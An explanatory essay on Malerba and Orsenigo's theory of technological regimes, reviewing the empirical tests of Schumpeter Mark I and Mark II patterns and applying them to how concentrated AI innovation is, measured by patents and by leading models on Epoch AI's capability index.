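# Malerba and Orsenigo's technological regimes and the concentration of the AI industry

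## What a technological regime is and why it should affect concentration

In the economics of innovation, a technological regime is the combination of four properties of a technology: opportunity (how likely a given amount of spending on search is to yield an innovation), appropriability (how well innovators can protect and profit from their results), cumulativeness (how far new innovations depend on earlier ones), and the knowledge base (what kind of knowledge innovators draw on). The economists Franco Malerba and Luigi Orsenigo developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why a few firms produce most of the innovations in some fields, such as organic chemicals, while in others, such as mechanical engineering, there are many innovators and they change over time. They worked with patents from the late 1960s to 1991, but the theory is general, so it also yields a prediction for artificial intelligence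 (AI), where a small group of organisations builds the most capable systems.

### Schumpeter's two accounts of innovation

Malerba and Orsenigo start from a difference between two books by the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1912), the innovator is an entrepreneur, usually an outsider to the field, who founds a new firm alongside the old ones and drives some of them out of business. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), large established companies innovate in their own research laboratories, and the entrepreneur is becoming unnecessary.

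Schumpeter treated the contrast largely as one between historical stages. The American economist Sidney Winter (1983) observed in *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes* that entrepreneurs still thrive in some industries at the same time as they hardly appear in others. History alone cannot explain that difference, so Winter looked for the cause in the technologies themselves.

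Economists now call the two patterns Schumpeter Mark I and Schumpeter Mark II. Under Mark I, or "widening", concentration is low, the ranking of innovators is unstable and many innovators are new. Under Mark II, or "deepening", a few firms hold most of the innovations, their ranking is stable and newcomers are rare.

### Simulated industries

The idea of a regime grew out of computer simulations that Winter built with Richard Nelson. *Forces Generating and Limiting Concentration under Schumpeterian Competition* (Nelson and Winter, 1978) found that concentration in its model industry depended on how fast potential productivity grew, how well firms could imitate one another, and how much firms with market power held back investment. The first two are early versions of opportunity and appropriability. Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) examined the wider question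 of whether society must accept concentration to get innovation. But these simulations started with a given set of firms (sixteen identical ones, for example) and allowed no entry, so they could not show when newcomers matter.

Winter's 1983 working paper, published as a journal article in 1984, added the entry of new firms. In the model, every firm makes the same product and competes on productivity. A firm can spend money on research for a chance to innovate, and separately on imitation for a chance to copy a rival. It keeps the best technique it has found. Profitable firms grow, and firms that keep losing money leave. Outsiders enter when research outside the industry produces a technique that looks profitable.

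Winter ran this model once under each of two regimes, both with an expected supply of one innovative outsider every five years. In the "entrepreneurial" regime, there is a lot of relevant research outside the industry, each unit of research seldom succeeds, and an innovation completely replaces a firm's old technique. In the "routinized" regime, there is little outside research, each unit is ten times as productive, and an innovation only partly replaces the old technique. The firm's new productivity is then centred on the geometric mean of its old level and the level the new idea would give alone.

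That last assumption accounts for much of the established firm's advantage. Suppose an established firm with a productivity of 0.40 and an outsider both find an idea worth 0.50. The firm combines the idea with what it already knows and reaches √(0.40 × 0.50), or about 0.45. The outsider can combine it only with public knowledge, which Winter set at 0.133, and so reaches √(0.133 × 0.50), or about 0.26.

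After forty simulated years, the entrepreneurial industry had 14 firms, and the largest four held 52% of the market. The routinized industry had 8 firms, and the largest four held 84%. Eight innovative newcomers entered the entrepreneurial industry after its founder, while only three entered the routinized industry, the last in about the ninth year. The entrepreneurial industry was also concentrated for a time. One firm had more than half the market ten years before the end, but it finished with 16%. The routinized industry ended with higher productivity and a lower price, so in this example concentration did not hurt buyers.

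Winter offered these two runs, which used hand-picked settings, only as extended numerical examples. They show that differences in technology alone can produce something like Schumpeter's two worlds, but not how often this happens in real industries.

### The four conditions

Winter's two regimes differ in several ways at once. Malerba and Orsenigo separated these differences so that each could be measured and its effect predicted separately. *Technological regimes and firm behavior* (Malerba and Orsenigo, 1993) described a regime by its opportunity, appropriability, cumulativeness and the complexity of its knowledge base. *Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation* (Malerba and Orsenigo, 1995) then found, in patents from Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, that patterns of innovation differ between technologies but are much the same for a given technology in all four countries. This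 suggested that the main cause of these patterns was the technology rather than national institutions. *Technological Regimes and Sectoral Patterns of Innovative Activities* (Malerba and Orsenigo, 1997) proposed the regime as the explanation. *Technological Regimes and Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation* (Breschi, Malerba and Orsenigo, 2000) gave the fullest statement of the expected effects, and the definitions here follow that paper.

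Opportunity is the likelihood of innovating for a given amount of money spent on search. High opportunity raises the expected return on research, which draws in firms that have not innovated before. It also gives them more scientific and technical knowledge to start from. As more firms enter, innovation is spread across more of them, and frequent innovations change how the firms rank.

Appropriability is how well innovators can protect an innovation from imitation and profit from it, whether through patents, secrecy or the difficulty of copying. When it is high, less knowledge spills over to rivals, so leaders keep their advantage, the ranking of firms becomes more stable and newcomers have little outside knowledge to use. The effect on the total amount of innovation is less clear, because strong protection encourages each firm to spend more on research but keeps other firms from using the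 results.

Cumulativeness is the degree to which today's innovations depend on earlier ones. When it is high, past innovators are more likely to innovate again, which also favours concentration and a stable ranking of innovators and puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Breschi and colleagues note that knowledge can accumulate in the technology, in the firm, in the market (where success breeds success) or across the industry through spillovers. Their predictions concern accumulation in the technology and the firm. If knowledge builds up across the industry, newcomers can draw on it too, and the case for expecting concentration weakens.

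The knowledge base is the kind of knowledge that innovation draws on. It is generic when it comes from basic science and specific when it comes from applied science. Breschi and colleagues predict that a generic knowledge base favors established firms. They accept that basic science could in principle help every firm, since it is mostly public. But a firm usually needs costly research of its own before it can absorb general findings and turn them into products, and established firms have already paid for that research. Applied knowledge is closer to ready for use, so newcomers can profit from it sooner.

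The table shows the expected sign of each effect. A plus means that the condition should raise the outcome, other things equal, and a dash means that Breschi and colleagues made no prediction.

| Condition | Concentration | Stability of ranking | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| High opportunity | + or − | + or − | + |
| High appropriability | + | + | − |
| High cumulativeness | + | + | − |
| Generic knowledge | + | – | − |
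| Specific knowledge | − | – | + |

### Why opportunity can work in either direction

Opportunity is the only condition that could either raise or lower concentration, and its role in the theory has changed from paper to paper. Malerba and Orsenigo (1994), in *Are Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation Country Specific, Technology Specific or Both?*, attributed high opportunity to both Mark I and Mark II. Breschi and colleagues (2000) linked Mark II to low opportunity, but said that high opportunity could also lead to it when appropriability is high. Among more recent summaries, Fontana, Martinelli and Nuvolari (2021), in *Regimes reloaded! A reappraisal of Schumpeterian patterns of innovation, 1977–2011*, write that opportunity under Mark II "can be either high or low". Malerba, Cantner and Breschi (2021), in *Introduction to the special issue in honor of Luigi Orsenigo*, describe it as "medium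 or high".

Opportunity determines how much a firm can gain from each innovation, and the other conditions determine whether it can keep that gain. If each innovation improves a product by 10%, a firm five innovations ahead of its rival has a product about 1.6 times as good. If each brings a 50% improvement, the same lead makes the product about 7.6 times as good. Where rivals can copy quickly, such a gap never opens, and larger improvements mainly give outsiders more chances to overtake the leader. Where rivals cannot copy and each innovation requires the one before, larger improvements put the leader out of reach. The computer industry is an example, since *The Dynamics and Evolution of Industries* (Malerba and Orsenigo, 1994) rates it high on opportunity, appropriability and cumulativeness.

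The positive effect on entry also looks less certain. In Winter's routinized regime, an outsider starts from public knowledge that does not improve, so the faster the frontier moves, the sooner innovative entry stops.

Rapid progress in a technology such as AI does not by itself favour either pattern. Newcomers should keep displacing the leaders if rivals can copy advances and past success gives little help with the next one, but a few developers should end up far ahead if advances are hard to copy and build on one another inside the firm. Because the theory allows both outcomes, anyone who looks at concentration first can fit the theory to it afterwards. A fair test therefore has to measure appropriability and cumulativeness separately from concentration. Rapid progress also differs from high opportunity, which concerns the yield from a given amount of money. A field can advance quickly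 because its firms spend more every year, even while each unit of spending yields less.

On the life-cycle view, an industry begins as Mark I, when designs are unsettled and entry is cheap, and becomes Mark II as it matures. The typewriter industry fits this pattern. The first model went on sale in 1873, a dominant design appeared in 1899, and by the early twentieth century the industry was concentrating around five producers. The semiconductor industry fits it badly, because each dominant design soon gave way to a new technology that unsettled the industry again. Breschi and colleagues set these changes aside by treating conditions as constant throughout their study period, 1978 to 1991, which is a stronger assumption for a young technology than for an old one.

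### Measuring concentration, ranking and entry

Breschi and colleagues used patent applications to compute three measures of the outcomes. C4 is the share of innovations held by the top four innovators. STABILITY is the Spearman rank correlation between innovators' rankings in two successive periods. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. ENTRY is the share of the second period's innovations made by firms new to the technology. The first period was 1978–85 and the second was 1986–91. C4 was calculated over both periods combined.

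An invented example with five firms shows how they work.

| Firm | Innovations, period one | Innovations, period two | Total | Rank, period one | Rank, period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 2 |

The top four firms over both periods, A, B, C and E, account for 230 of the 250 innovations, so C4 is 92%. Only E is new in period two, and it accounts for 40 of that period's 150 innovations, so ENTRY is 27%. STABILITY is calculated from the change in each firm's rank. The squared changes are 0, 4, 0, 1 and 9, which sum to 14. With n firms, the coefficient is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30.

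E's arrival accounts for most of that instability. Among the four firms active in both periods, only B and C change places, so the coefficient is 0.80. Malerba and Orsenigo used both versions of the coefficient in their 1994 study of six countries, because a stable group of leaders can coexist with considerable movement among other firms.

The 92% also needs careful interpretation, because C4 cannot fall below 80% when there are only five firms. With n firms, the minimum is 4/n, which occurs when they all have equal shares of the innovations. A count restricted to a handful of leading AI developers will therefore show high concentration almost automatically, and C4 means little without knowing how many firms were counted.

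ENTRY is easy to misread because it counts firms new to the technology, which may be old firms. A search-engine company that patents in AI for the first time is an entrant, just like a start-up. In a study of Italian high technology that Malerba and Orsenigo cite, only 63 of 141 entrants had never innovated in any field before.

### Terms from AI

Applying the theory to AI requires a few more terms. A frontier developer is an organisation whose models are among the most capable at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it accounts for much of the cost of competing at the frontier. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run and modify it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can let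 a follower reproduce some of a leading model's abilities without access to its parameters, so it counts as imitation in the sense relevant to appropriability.

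## Statistical tests across industries

The main test of the theory combines patent data, which measure how concentrated innovation was in each technology, with a survey of research executives, which gives some idea of the conditions their firms faced. Breschi and colleagues used applications to the European Patent Office between 1978 and 1991 by firms in Germany (108,118 patents), the United Kingdom (35,175) and Italy (15,175). The survey, PACE, covered 713 business units of the European Union's largest manufacturing firms. Limiting it to the three countries and to industries that matched a class of patents left 437 business units in 26 technology classes. Those classes account for about two-thirds of patenting in each country.

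### Turning opinions into scores

The executives rated a list of items from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Breschi and colleagues added up the ratings to get a score for each condition.

| Condition | What the executives rated | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Five outside sources of technical knowledge: suppliers, users, universities and public laboratories, joint ventures, affiliated firms | 5–25 |
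| Appropriability | Patents and secrecy as protection against copying, each for products and for processes | 4–20 |
| Cumulativeness | Frequent technical improvements as a way to make products hard or unprofitable to imitate | 1–5 |
| Generic knowledge | Public research in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics | 4–20 |
| Specific knowledge | Public research in six applied fields, including computing science and mechanical engineering | 6–30 |

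Two of the scores are loose measures of their concepts. The opportunity score reflects how much a business unit relies on outside knowledge, so an industry whose own laboratories are very productive could score low. The cumulativeness question is largely about imitation, so it is close to a second question on appropriability. Breschi and colleagues call it "a very rough indicator". Because the cumulativeness and appropriability scores overlap, Breschi and colleagues put them in separate regressions. The results therefore cannot distinguish a leader whom rivals fail to copy from one who keeps building on earlier work.

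### Civil engineering and organic chemicals

Breschi and colleagues used the patents to calculate the outcomes, C4, STABILITY and ENTRY, for each class in each country. They combined the three into a single score, SCHUMP, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several variables that captures as much of their joint variation as possible. This sum captured 83% of the variation in Germany, 81% in the United Kingdom and 68% in Italy, so the three measures tend to vary together. SCHUMP rises with C4 and STABILITY and falls with ENTRY. Classes with positive scores are closer to Mark II, and those with negative scores are closer to Mark I.

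The table gives averages across the countries for four classes.

| Class | C4 | STABILITY | ENTRY | SCHUMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering | 9.9% | −0.45 | 63.8% | −1.09 |
| Industrial machinery | 13.2% | −0.35 | 47.2% | −0.47 |
| Electronic components | 44.3% | −0.10 | 27.2% | 0.92 |
| Organic chemicals | 49.4% | 0.17 | 11.0% | 1.83 |
| All 26 classes | 32.4% | −0.17 | 38.4% | |

In civil engineering, the top four innovators held about a tenth of the patents, and newcomers accounted for almost two-thirds of later patents. In organic chemicals, the top four held about half, and newcomers accounted for about a ninth of later patents.

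STABILITY was negative on average, even in most Mark II classes, probably because many firms patented in only one of the two periods and so ranked well in one list and at the bottom of the other. Rankings in Mark II classes are therefore stable only in comparison with those in other classes.

Nine classes were Mark I in every country and nine were Mark II in every country. The other eight varied by country. Computers, for example, were Mark I only in the United Kingdom. Technology clearly matters, but it did not determine the pattern by itself for almost a third of the classes.

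### The size of each effect

A regression estimates how much an outcome changes when one score rises by a point and the other scores stay the same. Breschi and colleagues also allowed for fixed differences between countries. Their coefficients appear below, with "n.s." for those that are not statistically significant.

| Score | C4 (points) | ENTRY (points) | STABILITY | SCHUMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
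| Opportunity | −0.337 n.s. | 0.779 | −0.006 | −0.031 |
| Appropriability | 1.197 | −1.089 | 0.007 | 0.058 |
| Cumulativeness | 2.448 | −1.683 | 0.007 n.s. | 0.095 |
| Generic knowledge | 0.506 n.s. | −0.657 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Specific knowledge | −0.411 | 0.557 | −0.009 | −0.035 |
| Variance explained | 6.1% | 39.6% | 38.6% | 12.0% |

The cumulativeness row comes from regressions in which that score replaced appropriability. Everything else comes from the regressions with appropriability.

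All the coefficients have the signs the theory predicts, and some of the effects are large. The appropriability score runs from 4 to 20, so moving from the bottom to the top adds 16 × 1.197, or about 19 percentage points, to C4. That is roughly half the gap between civil engineering and organic chemicals. Moving across the full range of the cumulativeness score adds about 10 points.

Even so, the regression for C4 explains only about 6% of the variance. C4 has a standard deviation of about 17.4 points across classes and countries. If the 437 business units had the same spread, knowing every score would reduce the typical prediction error only to about 16.8 points. The regressions for ENTRY and STABILITY explain far more of the variance, but much of that comes from differences between countries. Other things equal, ENTRY was 27 points higher in Italy than in Germany, and 10 points higher in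 the United Kingdom than in Germany. Breschi and colleagues calculated SCHUMP separately for each country, which largely removes such differences, and the regression for SCHUMP explains 12% of the variance.

The weak results may be partly due to the survey rather than the theory. The regressions use each executive's answers instead of industry averages because some industries had very few respondents. One person's opinion is a noisy measure of an industry's conditions, which tends to make real effects harder to detect.

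The number of observations creates the opposite problem. All the business units in a given class and country share the same C4, so the 437 answers correspond to at most 73 different outcomes (26 classes in three countries, minus the five classes with no Italian respondents). The significance tests do not account for this, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are.

The appropriability result held in several checks. When Breschi and colleagues entered patents and secrecy separately, both were associated with Mark II. They also included average value added as a proxy for barriers to entry in the product market. It too was associated with Mark II, and including it barely changed the other coefficients. High entry costs may therefore contribute to concentration alongside the technological regime.

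These results do not establish cause. The survey describes conditions around 1990–92, at or after the end of the patent period, and nearly all the business units belonged to the 500 largest European manufacturers. Executives whose firms already dominated a technology may have reported that patents and secrecy worked well because their firms had few capable rivals.

### Opportunity under strong protection

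In the theory, high opportunity can increase concentration when leaders can protect their gains. Breschi and colleagues tested this with an interaction term, which lets the effect of one score depend on the level of another. They found that opportunity reduced concentration, but less so where appropriability was stronger. They did not find that the effect reversed, as the theory allows. They described the test without giving coefficients, so readers cannot work out whether the effect would reach zero near the top of the appropriability scale. The idea that rich opportunities put a few well-protected firms far ahead still depends mainly on theoretical models.

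### A second test with newer data

Fontana and colleagues repeated the analysis in the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics* with about 4.2 million patent families (groups of filings for the same invention) from 11 countries and 44 industries. They replaced PACE with the Community Innovation Survey, a recurring survey of European firms, and used patent citations to measure two of the conditions. They call the result a "quasi-replication" because so many measures changed. Gaps in the survey limited the regressions to Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, the same three countries as before.

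| Condition | New measure | Effect in 2000 | Effect in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Number of firms that rated outside sources of knowledge highly important | Towards Mark I | Towards Mark II |
| Appropriability | Firms with innovations new to the market, relative to firms with innovations new to themselves | Towards Mark II | Towards Mark II |
| Cumulativeness | Citations to earlier patents | Towards Mark II | Not significant |
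| Knowledge base | Citations to literature other than patents | Generic knowledge towards Mark II | Towards Mark II, but significant only when tested alone |

The four conditions together explained about 9% of the variance in SCHUMP. Allowing for differences between countries and periods raised this to 17%.

Appropriability had the expected effect in every version of the regression. But the new measure shows how original an industry's innovations are, and an original product can still be easy to copy. Fontana and colleagues concede that the measure is probably a much more imperfect indicator than the PACE answers. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, but they measured different things.

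The reversal on opportunity is harder to explain. The earlier score was a rating, while the new one is a count of firms, so it partly depends on industry size. But size does not obviously explain the new sign, because one would expect an industry with more firms to be less concentrated. Fontana and colleagues suspected that a few industries caused the reversal, but dropping the oil refining and the rubber and plastics industries did not change the result. They also suggest that firms with well-organised research make better use of outside knowledge. This has not been tested directly, so the sign of the effect remains open.

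The change of measure could explain the whole difference for cumulativeness. Patents cite other firms' inventions as well as the owner's, so an industry in which firms build on each other's published work scores high even if no firm has an advantage. The count is therefore a poor measure of accumulation inside the firm, which the prediction depends on.

SCHUMP also became a weaker summary. It captured 49% of the variation in its three components, compared with a minimum of one third for the best weighted sum of any three standardised variables. The weight on C4 was only 0.18 in China and 0.29 in the United States, where the weights on STABILITY and ENTRY were about 0.67 and −0.67. A high SCHUMP in either country therefore means mainly that newcomers are rare and the ranking is stable. In Japan and South Korea, the weights grouped high concentration with high entry and instability, contrary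 to the Mark I and Mark II patterns.

Over time, average SCHUMP rose from below zero towards Mark II in almost all 11 countries. The change was fast in Germany and Japan and slow in Italy and China. Fontana and colleagues examined three countries by industry and found the same rise in nearly every industry. They suggest that many technologies may have matured at the same time, or that large firms may be taking over innovation generally, as Schumpeter expected in 1942. The second explanation is awkward for a theory of technological regimes because it would put part of the cause outside the individual technology.

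Some of the early rise may also come from the choice of periods. The paper's appendix lists 1986–92 and 1991–97, then four-year periods that each overlap the previous one by two years. Firms that patent in the shared years appear in both periods, which by itself lowers ENTRY and raises STABILITY.

### Differences between firms in the same industry

Both tests assume that firms in an industry face much the same conditions and respond in similar ways. Srholec and Verspagen (2012), in *The Voyage of the Beagle into innovation*, examined this assumption with survey answers from firms in 13 countries, which they reduced to four ingredients of innovation (research, users, external sources and production). Some of the variation in these ingredients lay between industries and countries, but far more lay among firms within them. When cluster analysis grouped similar firms across industries and countries,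 the groups explained much more of the variation than industry or country did. This comparison slightly favours the groups, because cluster analysis forms them so that their members are alike.

Coad (2017), in *Persistent heterogeneity of R&D intensities within sectors*, found that differences between industries accounted for about 37% of the variation in research spending as a share of sales among 2,409 of the world's largest research spenders in 2015. With broader industry categories, the figure was 28%. Differences within industries did not shrink between 2000 and 2015, although industry remained a statistically meaningful category. *Firm heterogeneity within industries* (2013) found that industry explained little about how firms search for innovations, but that structural features of the industry had a stronger influence on firms' innovation.

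Fontana and colleagues reply that firms within an industry may differ to some extent, but that the industry still shapes innovation "in a major way". Their data cannot show whether the industry matters more than differences among firms, because they measured whole industries and not the variation within them. A better defence is that the theory concerns how innovations are distributed among an industry's firms. Four firms can hold half the patents in organic chemicals whether or not they organise their research alike. Differences among firms are a more serious problem for the survey scores, because one executive's answers may not describe the conditions facing everyone else in the industry.

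### From past industries to AI

These results can suggest at most the direction of an effect in AI. Strong appropriability should go with higher concentration, since both tests found that effect. If AI executives' answers added up to 20, the maximum on the PACE scale, and the other scores were equal, the regression would predict a C4 about 10 points higher than for a technology at the midpoint of 12 (8 × 1.197 = 9.6). But the typical error is about 17 points, so AI could easily turn out to be the less concentrated of the two.

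The percentages also do not apply to worldwide competition between AI developers. C4 in these regressions is a share of one country's patents. Breschi and colleagues studied only manufacturing industries and counted companies within the same business group as separate innovators. Fontana and colleagues added one service industry, computer programming and consultancy, which supplied less than 1% of their patents.

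Secrecy raises the appropriability score, but innovations that firms keep secret don't appear in patent data. If the leaders in a technology rely on secrecy more than their followers do, patent data will understate how concentrated that technology is.

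## How concentrated AI innovation is, in patents and in frontier models

AI innovation is widely dispersed when measured by patents but highly concentrated when measured by leading models. Thousands of organisations patent in AI, most of them only once, and the top four hold a much smaller share of patents than the top four did in the average technology that Breschi and colleagues studied. The most capable models come from about a dozen developers, and only three of those have held the lead since March 2023.

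### AI patents from 2000 to 2016

Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, searched the titles and abstracts of patents worldwide for AI keywords. They found 101,594 patent families and matched them to 23,915 applicants, including firms and universities. Their yearly measures resemble Malerba and Orsenigo's C4, STABILITY and ENTRY.

| Measure | Start | End |
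|---|---|---|
| Applicants active in the year | 804 (2000) | 5,531 (2016) |
| Share of the top 50 applicants | about 50% (early 2000s) | below 30% (mid-2010s) |
| Rank correlation with the previous year | about 0.3 (2000) | below 0.1 (2016) |
| First-time applicants as a share of those active | about 55% (mid-2000s) | almost 70% (mid-2010s) |
| Average age of first-time applicants | 19 years (2006) | 12 years (2016) |

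Damioli and colleagues interpret these trends as a Mark I pattern. The same applicants' ranking in non-AI patents hardly changed, with a correlation of about 0.85, so the instability was specific to AI.

The top 50's share fell because thousands of small applicants joined the field, making it less concentrated. The top 50 still filed more than before, with roughly 1,200 patent families in 2000 and roughly 4,000 in 2016. They were 6% of active applicants in 2000 and only 0.9% in 2016, so on average they went from filing about 8 times as many families as the average applicant to about 30 times as many.

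The entry figures are also not directly comparable with ENTRY, because ENTRY is a share of innovations, while Damioli and colleagues counted applicants, giving an applicant with one patent the same weight as one with a hundred.

The data stop in 2016, before large language models, and include too few applicants from the United States. The journal version, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, 2025), keeps the findings on concentration and entry but accepts that AI may be a radical change within information technology rather than a new paradigm. On the life-cycle view, a young technology should look like Mark I anyway, so the years after 2016 matter more.

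### AI patents from 2006 to 2024

Montagna's master's thesis at the University of Pavia, *Artificial Intelligence as a Hybrid Schumpeterian Technological Regime* (2026), covers those years. Montagna used patent classes to select 19,459 AI patents by 7,019 applicants. Counting each patent once per applicant gives 24,305 "mentions".

IBM leads the patent applicants with 1,606 mentions, followed by Microsoft (779), Google (534) and Adobe (387). These four hold 13.6% of all mentions (C4), and the top five hold 14.7%. The C4 is close to the 13.2% for industrial machinery in the tests by Breschi and colleagues, and far below their average of 32.4%. About 73% of the applicants appear only once.

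Montagna also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for each year. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized applicants that would produce the same HHI.

| Year | HHI | Equivalent number of equal-sized applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 33 | 302 |
| 2021 | 233 | 43 |
| 2024 | 75 | 133 |

Concentration rose sevenfold in nine years and then fell by two-thirds, but even at its peak it was low. Montagna counts Microsoft under two names and lists X, a sister company of Google, separately. Combining the two Microsoft entries and counting X with Google raises C4 only to 14.8%.

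First-time applicants' share of active applicants fell from 93% in 2012 to 55% in 2024, the opposite of the earlier trend. Their number still reached a high of 854 in 2024. Part of the fall in share is automatic, because the data begin in 2006 and the pool of past applicants who can return grows every year.

Changes over time in these data may also reflect changes in coverage. The number of active applicants jumped from 106 in 2011 to 459 in 2012. About 93% of the patenting is from the United States, but the dataset is small even for that country. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 122,511 AI patents granted worldwide in 2023, of which 14%, or about 17,000, came from the United States. Montagna's total for 19 years is only slightly larger than that US figure for one year. China accounted for 70% of the 2023 patents but is nearly absent from the thesis.

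### The case for a hybrid regime

Montagna concludes that AI is a "hybrid" regime, with Mark I at its edge, where many newcomers arrive, and Mark II at its core, where a small group files heavily and keeps coming back. The number of returning applicants rose from 34 in 2012 to 709 in 2024. The leading 15 applicants also patent in more fields, averaging about 5 patent classes each in 2015 and 18 in 2024.

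This is weak evidence for a separate kind of regime. Damioli and colleagues point out that patent counts are usually very uneven, so a Mark I technology can also have a few applicants with many patents and many applicants with few. Montagna also infers appropriability from concentration, and cumulativeness from the persistence of leading applicants, which makes the argument circular.

The core group of applicants in these patent data also does not match the group of firms building frontier AI. Bank of America, Boeing and Ford are among the top 20 applicants, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The hybrid reading makes more sense as a claim about two layers, with many firms applying AI and few building the most capable models. Montagna suggests such a division, but the patent counts do not separate the layers. Counts of models come closer to measuring the second layer.

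### Who has built the leading models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its table of 1 September 2026 lists models with their developers, release dates and scores. The measures of concentration, stability and entry below are new calculations from that table, and Epoch AI does not publish them.

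Between September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, and August 2026, 13 models set a new record. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. That gives an HHI of about 6,200, equivalent to 1.6 equal-sized developers.

The lead in frontier AI passes between models much more often than between developers. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model had led for much more than three months. But OpenAI's record-setting models were often replaced by other OpenAI models. From 12 September 2024 to 1 September 2026, OpenAI led 83% of the time, Anthropic 12% and Google 5%.

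Records cover only the very top. Splitting the whole table into two years gives a wider view.

| Measure | Sept 2024–Aug 2025 | Sept 2025–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models listed | 67 | 75 |
| C4 | 70% | 60% |
| Records set by OpenAI | 5 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| ENTRY | – | 15% |

OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic were the top four in both years. The entrants, developers with no model in the first year, were Z.ai, MiniMax, Thinking Machines and Nvidia. Z.ai and Nvidia had released models before September 2024, and without them ENTRY falls to 7%. Both figures are close to the 11% for organic chemicals, a strongly Mark II technology, though the periods used for chemicals were several years long.

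C4 depends partly on which models Epoch AI tests. For example, the first year includes six sizes of a single Alibaba coding model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses another Epoch AI list, which covers "notable" models chosen for reasons such as technical advances or wide use. The same four developers made 49 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 52%.

The top four had a 39% share for 2024 in the previous edition's chart, but this does not establish a rise because that edition listed 61 models for 2024, and the next edition revised the total to 98.

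### Stability among the leaders

The next table ranks the nine developers with models in both years by their best score in each year.

| Developer | Best score, 2024–25 | Rank | Best score, 2025–26 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.00 | 1 | 161.71 | 2 |
| xAI | 146.91 | 2 | 156.15 | 6 |
| Google | 145.84 | 3 | 157.12 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 144.77 | 4 | 156.42 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 144.44 | 5 | 162.48 | 1 |
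| DeepSeek | 141.97 | 6 | 155.18 | 7 |
| Moonshot | 140.58 | 7 | 157.33 | 3 |
| Mistral | 135.33 | 8 | 142.51 | 9 |
| Meta | 133.03 | 9 | 155.16 | 8 |

The rank correlation is 0.55, which suggests a fairly stable order. Among the first year's top five, it is −0.30, which suggests that the order partly reversed. Adding the seven developers with models in only one year, and ranking them last for the year they missed, raises the overall correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. Developers far behind the leaders mostly stay behind, so the ranking looks more stable as the list gets longer.

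With only five firms, the coefficient is very weak evidence. If the firms were ranked at random, it would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so −0.30 could easily arise by chance. The coefficient is also very sensitive to small score differences. Another of Epoch AI's tables puts OpenAI's best model 0.29 points ahead of Anthropic's instead of 0.77 points behind, and swapping those two firms changes the coefficient from −0.30 to 0.10. In the second year, the developers ranked third to eighth were only about two points apart, roughly the margin of error on a single score.

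Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, shows the same pattern. In the scores Stanford HAI reports for February 2025 and March 2026, the correlation between the two dates is 0.39 for seven developers and −0.60 for the five that scored highest in February 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, and a 22-point lead on this kind of scale means winning about 53% of the votes.

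OpenAI ranked fourth on Arena while it led Epoch AI's index, so rankings also depend on the test. Stanford HAI warns that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

### Entry and retreat at the frontier

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the best their models must be. The table below counts developers whose best model was within a given distance of the record. The record has risen by about 14 points a year, so 5 points is roughly four months of progress.

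| Distance from the record | End of August 2025 | End of August 2026 | Joined | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 2 | Anthropic | Google, xAI |
| 10 points | 7 | 8 | Meta | None |
| 15 points | 8 | 11 | Meta, MiniMax, Thinking Machines, Z.ai | Mistral |

The frontier is shrinking under the narrowest definition but growing under the widest. The narrowest definition is also sensitive to small differences in score, since Moonshot missed the 2026 cut-off by 0.15 points.

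Some developers have clearly gained or lost ground. Moonshot's first model in the table, from July 2025, was about 7 points behind the record. A year later, only Anthropic and OpenAI had better models. Thinking Machines first appeared in July 2026, with a model about as capable as OpenAI's best in October 2025.

Mistral was 2.5 points behind the record in July 2024 and 19 points behind in April 2026. Meta fell from 1 point behind in July 2024 to nearly 12 behind in April 2025, then recovered to 6 behind a year later. Meta would therefore count as an exit from the frontier or an entrant to it, depending on the dates chosen.

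In *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI also defines a frontier model by training compute instead of capability, as one that ranked in the top ten when it was released. This definition works for tracking compute but not for explaining concentration, because it leaves out any developer that reaches the same capability with less compute and so assumes that compute is important.

### Why patents miss the frontier developers

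Most of the leading developers file few patent applications. Axios reported in *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) that OpenAI filed 27 US patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic seven. xAI and DeepSeek filed none for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic made 11 of the 13 record-setting models, but their combined 34 applications were less than a tenth of the 460 from IBM, which has no model in Epoch AI's table.

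IBM's lead in Montagna's data is based on a 19-year total. But in 2025 it ranked fourth in US AI patent applications, behind Samsung (682), Google (671) and Microsoft (585), according to IFI Claims' *Inventing AI*.

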